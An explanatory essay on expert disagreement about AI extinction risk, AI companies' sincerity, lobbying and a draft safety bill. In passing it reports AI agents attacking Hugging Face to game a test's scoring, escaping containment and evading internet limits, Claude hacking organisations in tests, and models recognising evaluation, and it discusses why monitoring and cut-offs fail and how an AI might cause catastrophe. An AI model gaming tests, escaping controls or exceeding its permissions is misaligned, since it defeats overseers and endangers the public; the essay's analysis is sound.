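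Critics also object to the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the argument that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns in 2025, only 3% named existential risk as their main one. The survey's response rate was just 4%, though, and its result is compatible with Grace's, because someone can worry mostly about deepfakes and still think that AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity. Grace's own respondents showed a similar pattern in 2024, when 83% considered AI-made false information a cause for substantial or extreme concern and only 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

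A survey with a truly self-selected sample gave a different result. Before a public event at Harvard University on AI and extinction, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of Grace's question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried about extinction than people who publish papers on machine learning.

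Surveys that use a lower threshold for disaster find higher probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the risks had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if business continued as usual, or five with practical precautions. The experts' examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The hijacked internet that Amodei fears could cost several times $100 billion without killing anyone.

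### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. In spring 2026 it asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Both groups expected AI to reach that success rate on tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half in April.

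These are forecasts of rapid progress, but the founders expect even faster progress. Summarizing the panel's earlier results, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported that industry leaders predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the experts expected it to take longer. An expert can therefore agree with Amodei about every danger of powerful AI but be less worried than he is about the next two years.

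The institute also corrected a figure from the same panel, which had circulated as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* now explains that the average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match for events. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could give that answer if he expected about a quarter of his colleagues to call it rapid.

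Smaller polls from autumn 2026 suggest that researchers remain divided. Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, and 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%, others called the evidence very weak, and others thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

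### Researchers who are more alarmed than the founders

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding.

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. They don't write its aims into it directly, and they cannot read its aims off the result. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to behave in some way does not make it want what its trainers want. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants came to enjoy sweetness itself and invented calorie-free sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would likewise end up with strange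 preferences, and that keeping humans healthy and free would be an efficient way to satisfy very few of them. In their view, it would get its way because it would be much more capable than people, and everyone would die without a chance to learn from the mistake.

Amodei's main objection to pessimists is that they imagine a machine pursuing one narrow goal with perfect consistency. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on that assumption. They expect AI to have many odd drives, and think this would be no safer because people could be in the way of all of them. The main disagreement is about the humanlike characters that models learn from text. Amodei thinks careful training can make a good character stable. Yudkowsky thinks a model, like a sober actor playing a drunk, can imitate a kind person without being anything like one.

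The evidence so far does not settle whether developers can give advanced AI good aims. In Anthropic's cheating experiment, Claude decided that it was a bad person and acted accordingly, as one would expect if models have characters. But Anthropic did not intend that result, and Yudkowsky and Soares predict this kind of surprise. Their certainty is the weakest part of their case. Giving a machine good aims may well be hard, but it does not follow that every attempt would fail, or that developers could learn nothing useful from weaker models first.

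MIRI wants an international agreement to stop development. Its researcher Aaron Scher said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligence built "with our current methods and our current understanding" would go catastrophically wrong. Amodei also thinks current understanding is inadequate, but he asks for an extra year or two of research, while MIRI expects the problem to take far longer.

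Some people who have worked at frontier companies also give higher figures than the founders do. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), himself a sceptic, lists both estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The estimates are hard to compare because Irving named no date and Williams attached a condition.

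### Alarmed researchers outside the companies

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. Hinton and Bengio now fear that this technology could kill everyone, but LeCun does not. All three are among the people who understand it best, so technical skill alone cannot explain their disagreement.

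Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. He thinks an AI could cause chaos just by talking to people, and could also design computer and biological viruses. Hinton has suggested giving AI something like a mother's instincts, because a baby is one of the few examples of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one. Nobody knows how to train such an instinct or test whether it is genuine.

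Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, attributes more of the danger to agency, meaning a system's ability to pursue goals by acting in the world. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI". It would explain and predict events without having goals of its own, and could check the plans of other AI systems before they act. But a good enough predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A user could ask it which of a thousand actions would most likely make him rich, take that action, and ask again. Bengio's design would therefore need rules about who may use it and for what, as well as the technical work.

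Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the dangers more concretely in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. He says an AI that considered people an obstacle might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or start a nuclear war by persuading people or hacking early warning systems. It might also use a method nobody has thought of, just as chimpanzees could not list all the ways humans might wipe them out. He does not fear this from current systems. For the next year or two, he is more worried about people misusing AI, for example in a terrorist attack.

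Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI before he founded a research non-profit, thinks there is less time. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

In 2015, Sam Altman made nearly all the points in Hinton's and Russell's accounts of the danger. Hinton's 10% estimate is at the bottom of Musk's range and well below Amodei's figure.

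### The doubters

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). One of his main reasons is that he believes models trained mainly on text learn too little about how the physical world works to reach human-level intelligence. This objection concerns current methods and therefore timing, since LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually and is trying to build better ones himself.

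His other reason is that intelligence does not produce a desire to dominate, as he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). In their view, humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals that compete for rank, whereas a machine would have only the aims people gave it.

The usual reply is that almost any aim gives a machine a reason to seek power, and the attack on Hugging Face gives this some support. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, mainly to find out how a test was scoring them so that they could outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. They broke into the company even though nobody had given them a desire to dominate. But a break-in that did little damage is much less serious than a takeover, and LeCun can answer that it shows why developers should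 build firm limits into AI from the beginning.

He also thinks some remedies would do more harm than the danger they address. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will determine what information people see. A rule that only a few approved companies may build strong models would increase that danger.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, mainly doubts the explanations of how AI could cause human extinction. In 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In June 2023, after talking to researchers who feared extinction, he wrote in his newsletter, *The Batch*, that their arguments were too vague to assess and amounted to saying that it could happen.

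Critics who ask for specific scenarios have a point. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, conceded that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. Where analysts have examined specific scenarios, they have found obstacles. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that AI could not then cause the use of nuclear weapons because of the safeguards on them, though this could change if states gave AI a part in launch decisions. Russell's chimpanzee analogy is a fair answer to the demand for a complete list of scenarios. But it would apply equally well whether or not superintelligence were likely to kill people, so it can't be used to judge how large the risk is.

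On timing, Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity*, "We are very far away." He added that an escaped virus worries him much more than an escaped AI. He was comparing the virus with present AI systems, and he and Russell largely agree about those.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models are unreliable and will not lead to AGI by themselves. He still supports regulation, which LeCun often opposes. In 2023 he signed the letter asking for a six-month pause and told the US Senate that AI needed its own regulator. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he explained that a mediocre system can do great harm if enough people connect it to enough things.

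Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most developed sceptical case. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to resemble electricity, which transformed the economy over decades as factories changed their layout and workers learned new ways of working. They distinguish inventing a method, building a product with it and getting people to use the product. Progress in the laboratory may speed up the first step but do little to speed up the others, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences.

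They also doubt that a misaligned AI would get the chance to cause a catastrophe. A system that misread its instructions badly enough to destroy the world would probably misread instructions for minor tasks first, so its owners would not put it in charge of anything important. People can also control a machine without perfecting its aims by limiting its access, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs, as they already do with other dangerous equipment.

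This argument was tested in 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of an environment meant to contain them. The ordinary controls failed at one of the companies best equipped to apply them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the controls were poor and better ones are available. That is true, but it makes safety depend on companies applying good controls before they have an accident. The argument about small mistakes also holds only if a model behaves the same way in minor tasks as in major ones, which would not be true of a model that could tell when people were testing it.

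Narayanan and Kapoor may disagree with the founders most about the remedy. They think attempts to keep advanced AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer to make society more resilient, for instance by strengthening computer security, which would help whether or not superintelligence arrives. They also consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to base policy on.

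Researchers who doubt the risk may know less about the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts. This could explain why some respondents to a large survey were calm about the risk, but not why LeCun, Ng, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it, since they have debated these concepts in public for years. Familiarity may also be partly a result of worry, because people who find the concepts convincing are more likely to study them.

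### Similar estimates, different conclusions

The founders disagree with LeCun about the size of the risk. They disagree with Hinton, Bengio and Russell much more about how to respond to the risk than about its size. Risk estimates alone don't explain who builds advanced AI and who wants to stop it, since Amodei's estimate is higher than Hinton's.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the founders Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, but it did not ask anybody to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities backed it at first, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants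 urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the number had passed 50,000 by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again, but Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did not. A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, because people decline to sign statements for many reasons, including dislike of the wording. The evidence is stronger for Amodei, who has written that stopping is both infeasible and undesirable.

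Prothom Alo reports that Amodei has signed a weaker demand. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published by more than 1,000 technology employees in July 2026, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. Such a slowdown would apply to Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic, and it would let all of them continue their work. The letter also shows that support for slowing down extended beyond outside critics and a few executives.

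Two months later, Hinton and Bengio published a paper with company insiders, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Co-authors need only agree on what is in their paper, so their participation is little evidence of whether Pachocki or Clark would accept a prohibition. But it makes it harder to describe the dispute as one between frightened academics and unconcerned companies.

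The survey of December 2024 found no agreement about pace either. Asked what speed of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% of respondents chose a faster speed than at present, 29% the present speed and 34% a slower one. Support for "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. Half the sample put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. The totals do not show how this half answered the question about speed, and they may well have been keener on slowing down. But only about a third of all respondents chose a slower speed, so at least some of the worried half must have preferred the present speed or a faster one.

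The most direct comparison is between people at the same company. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, wrote on X when he resigned that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who kept his job making Anthropic's systems act on human values, publicly agreed and put the risk of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported.

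Coxon thought the companies understood the stakes and were "locked in a race to get there first". By his account, Anthropic's people believe they must build AI themselves because nobody else will act responsibly. He complained that they draw the wrong conclusion from the danger, not that they underestimate it.

Other insiders have split in the same way. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It chose them largely through its own contacts, so they are not a representative sample. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, and says he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Irving rejects the usual defence of staying in the race, that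 no company can safely stop alone. According to SMARTmania, he thinks the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and that any of them could simply stop.

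## Whether the warnings are sincere or serve the companies

Coxon did not doubt that the people building AI were afraid of it, but many outsiders suspect that the fear is partly for show. They say that warnings of catastrophe advertise the product's power, distract from the harm AI already does, or invite rules that shut out smaller competitors.

All three charges could be true and the warnings still correct. In 1906, the largest Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection, which gave them access to European markets and imposed costs on their smaller rivals, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026). Their motives had no bearing on whether the meat was clean. The founders' motives still matter, because most people cannot judge the evidence about superintelligence and have to rely on those who know the technology. If a founder gains by exaggerating, his word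 counts for less, and it makes sense to ask people who know the technology but don't sell it. Some of them are more alarmed than the founders. Eli Lifland of the non-profit AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing AI research as soon as possible.

### Warnings as advertising

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, is the most persistent of these critics. In May 2025 he said on the podcast *All-In* that Anthropic had a "pattern of trying to grab headlines" with the most sensational version of a legitimate concern, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). His examples included the company's warnings about biological weapons. Sacks agreed that loss of control and mass unemployment were worth worrying about, but objected that Anthropic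 claimed more than the evidence supported.

One theory is that warnings about a model help to sell it, because a customer who hears that it could break into a bank will assume that it can also do his accounts. The best example is Claude Mythos. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that this model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to selected partners. Alberto (2026) complained in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* that everyone else could see only the test scores. He thinks Mythos also worked as a lobbying tool. The Trump administration had opposed AI rules, but by May it was considering a government review of new models before their release.

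Warnings can also put people off. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had helped fuel a public backlash, particularly against data centres. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), Amodei replied that he had talked about risks and benefits about equally, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Baker and Sacks could both be right if the warnings win customers for Anthropic but increase local opposition to the whole industry's data centres.

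A better test came in July, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during security tests. The incident would have suited a company that wanted its model to sound dangerous. But Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the cause was a misconfigured test, not misaligned goals, though it later retreated from the letter. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who has worked for the advocacy group Encode, included the letter in a list of reasons to distrust the company. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The letter is evidence against the charge that the warnings are advertising, but it also suggests that Anthropic plays down danger when the danger is embarrassing.

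### Warnings as a distraction

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the linguist Emily Bender wrote a statement with two colleagues in response to the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. They wrote that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from the people and companies using it. They meant the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, and synthetic media that spread falsehoods. In their view, talk of a future apocalypse lets companies avoid blame for what they are doing now. This can happen even if everyone giving the warnings is sincere.

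Ramzanali and Lenhart make a milder version of this argument in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). They accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but point out that Congress never dealt with the surveillance and concentrated markets that AI companies now build on. For example, the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in autumn 2026 would let the government block a model over biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but not over AI-powered fraud, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

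Some evidence suggests that fear of catastrophe does not reduce people's other worries about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. The public can worry about many things at once, but a legislature passes only a few technology laws a year, so the experiments don't rule out distraction in Congress, where it would matter most.

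### Warnings as a barrier to competitors

Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, so "they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Two years later, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

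An audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $2 million audit would take a fifth of the money of a startup with $10 million in the bank, but a company with billions in revenue would barely notice it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes this argument and cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving any new major carriers. When Congress was considering rules for social media in 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said that a company as large as his "inherently just has the resources" to comply, and that a smaller one might struggle, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026).

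Sacks also questions the independence of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which Amodei had suggested as an embedded evaluator. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Jaan Tallinn, for instance, is an Anthropic investor who also funds groups that campaign for AI safety. He was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so his investment probably followed from his beliefs. But an evaluator with close ties to a company's owners has a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is sincere.

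Jack Clark of Anthropic called Sacks's 2025 attack "perplexing". He said simple rules, with thresholds to protect startups, could help the whole industry. In August 2026 Amodei said that people outside Silicon Valley often see regulation as a restraint on corporate power. Sacks replied that rules often exist because rich industry groups persuaded the government to write them. Both can cite plenty of examples, so the charge has to be judged by the details of particular bills.

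### The dispute over 10^25 operations

In October 2026, Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Sacks responded on X on 17 October in a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

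The draft would treat a model as "frontier" if training it took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are the additions and multiplications a computer performs. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, a standard choice since 2023, would need nine or ten months to do that much work at realistic efficiency. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup could afford.

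The leading models, Claude and Gemini, take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times this line, according to OhmyNews' *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?*. A line at 10^27 would therefore still cover roughly the companies that Amodei warns about. When Amodei published his November essay, Sacks wrote that a startup that fine-tunes an openly available 10^25 model (trains it further on its own data) "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

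Whether Sacks is right depends on whether the law would count the original developer's computing toward the startup's total, and on whether it would exempt small companies. SB 53, the California safety law that Anthropic supported in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A federal law with a similar revenue test could set the threshold at 10^25 without burdening many startups.

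Safety is also a reason to set the line low. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023. Training methods improve every year, so a developer who used that much computing today would get a far stronger model. Anyone who fears that AI will help people make viruses should care about what a model can do, not how far it trails the largest one. But the same progress makes such models cheaper and more common, so Sacks is right that a fixed line at 10^25 would cover more companies every year.

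Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had already published into legislative language. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he responded to four criticisms: the overriding of state laws, the government's power to block models, the amount of harm that would trigger that power, and whether the draft took account of the summer's hacking incidents. The compute threshold was not among them. Anthropic usually answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that the laws it has supported exempt smaller developers. That is a fair defence of its record on SB 53, but it does not explain why the new draft had a lower compute threshold.

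Cimino's four points were mainly a response to people who thought the draft was too weak. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could act, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The companies could also pay their own evaluators. Cimino said the harm threshold came from California law and should probably be reconsidered. Mowshowitz pointed out that even the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below that threshold.

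The draft's wide coverage and weak powers are close to what a self-interested market leader would want. Many smaller companies would have to do the paperwork, while Anthropic would rarely have to fear a ban. But the draft would also let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. That would most hurt the companies with the strongest unreleased models, including Anthropic. Cimino also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit regulation. The draft is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic would settle for than of what its executives believe.

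### Early warnings and costly delays

A company's action is evidence that it believes its own warnings if a company that didn't believe them would have been less likely to take that action. Suppose a sincere company would delay a training run 60% of the time and a cynical one 30%. A delay would then double the odds that the company is sincere, which is useful evidence but well short of proof.

The oldest warnings are the hardest to explain as marketing. Shane Legg gave his in 2011, when DeepMind had nothing to sell, and Sam Altman wrote his gloomiest essay before OpenAI existed. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI's founders expressed the same fears in private emails that emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit. This history shows that these men did not invent the danger to promote a product, but they may not be describing it accurately now that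 they have products to promote.

Journalists who cover the companies tend to think the warnings are sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely concerned but thought this made the company hypocritical. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* argues that the warnings are good marketing because they are sincere, and that they help Anthropic recruit researchers. If so, some of the company's sacrifices are smaller than they appear.

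Amodei answered Calvin with his own list of sacrifices, which includes refusing to sell to companies based in China, filtering requests about biology very aggressively, clashing with the US defence department, and delaying Mythos. He admitted that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. For the Mythos delay, that motive could be publicity. Amodei says that Anthropic held the model back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months, but the restricted access also got Mythos a lot of attention while hardly anyone could use it.

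On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and it moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

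Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, explains why the delay is a weak signal. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see training begin. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the announcement. The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, filed in October. In it, Anthropic told investors that it was postponing a training run by more than a month, and false statements to investors can lead to lawsuits. But the prospectus also shows that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as a demonstration of his principles.

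OpenAI's delays have mostly followed accidents. Axios and the Press Trust of India reported that it paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and paused more in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Later that month it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were concerned about unauthorised behaviour, as KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later.

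A company that cared only about money might have done the same. As Sacks argued in September, the companies would face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers do not want a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's pauses therefore show that it responds to visible failures, but they are little evidence of what it would give up to prevent a disaster that had not yet shown any signs, which is the kind its founders warn about.

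Sacks proposed his own test on 13 September, telling Anthropic and OpenAI that, as the frontier, they could slow down without anyone's permission. If they refused, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own. Sacks still accused it of regulatory capture on 30 November because it had kept lobbying for rules that would bind everyone else. But a company that sincerely fears a race would want to slow down and also lobby for such rules, since its own delay does not slow its competitors.

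### Lobbying and political money

Lobbying often reveals more about what companies want than speeches do, because fewer voters are watching. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harm from AI, which the governor vetoed. Altman had spent the previous year asking for public oversight of AI, though OpenAI said it wanted federal rules rather than state ones. Anthropic sought changes that weakened the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

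A year later, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it", The Decoder reported. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so it was easy to support for a company that already published much of the information, but Anthropic's competitors could have supported it just as easily.

By September 2026 OpenAI had moved closer to this position. The day after Coxon resigned, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, according to Malone News. But Greg Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's November proposal for limits on superintelligence, has been one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns against state AI laws. Until Congress passes a law, defeating the state ones leaves OpenAI with fewer rules to follow,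 though a person can prefer one national law to 50 state ones and still want strict limits.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. It also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and at least $90,000 in California over the past year to promote data centre construction, according to Mother Jones. Meta put $65 million into politics, largely to oppose regulation, and then withdrew $25 million. Its spending is consistent with what its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says, since he has never emphasised the risk of human extinction.

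The clearest conflict between Anthropic's words and its lobbying concerns state laws. In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. The company's 2026 draft would have overridden state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting in exchange for federal rules. Then, in his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should leave companies liable for the harm they cause, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

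Sacks saw a gap between Amodei's "high-minded words and his political operatives' mercenary deeds". Anthropic can answer that it changed its mind between the two. Cimino conceded on 18 October that the draft bill's wording on state laws was too imprecise and promised to revise it, according to iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). If the revised bill still stops states from passing stricter safety laws, that answer will no longer work.

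## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A founder who sincerely fears AI still needs a reason to build it. The usual one is that someone else will build it anyway, and less carefully. This is the counterfactual argument, which compares what happens if a company builds AI with what would have happened if it had not. It has four premises:

1. Someone will build advanced AI soon, whatever this company does.
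2. How well things go depends partly on who leads.
3. This company would be more careful than whoever would lead in its place.
4. Its entry would not speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

The first premise, that someone else will build advanced AI anyway, does not by itself justify building it. If a gang is certain to rob a bank tomorrow, that does not justify someone else robbing it today, unless today's robber would do less harm.

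### How founders have made the argument

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up-style pay if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

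Altman's email states the first premise and assumes the second. It gives no reason to expect the new laboratory to be safer than Google, apart from its non-profit ownership and a promise to support regulation. He added more safeguards over the following months. In June he proposed that five people govern the technology, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, and that the researchers' financial rewards should not depend on what they built. In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release anything that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published. These safeguards all concerned the laboratory's own conduct, so they did not address the fourth premise, which depends on how Google would react to a new competitor.

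Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, used similar reasoning in 2021. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company calls its existence "a calculated bet". It says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused laboratories at the frontier.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) adds a second reason to build. Some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in models close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Safety researchers therefore need access to frontier models, and Anthropic wanted an institution that would work with such models and put safety first. This reason requires Anthropic to stay close to the leaders, but not to win the race.

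In January 2026, Dario Amodei applied the argument to countries as well as companies. He wrote that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

### The condition in symbols

Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if another company leads, and *c* the lower risk if the careful company leads. Let *p* be the chance that entering the race makes the careful company the leader, and *a* the risk its entry adds by making everyone race faster.

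If the careful company stays out, the risk is *r*. If it enters, the risk is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*r* + *a*. Entry therefore lowers the risk only if

*p*(*r* − *c*) > *a*

Suppose *p* is 0.25, *r* is 20% and *c* is 12%. The gain is 0.25 × (20 − 12), or 2 percentage points, so entry helps only if racing adds less than that. The total risk falls from 20% to 19% if racing adds 1 point, but rises to 21% if it adds 3. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the four quantities.

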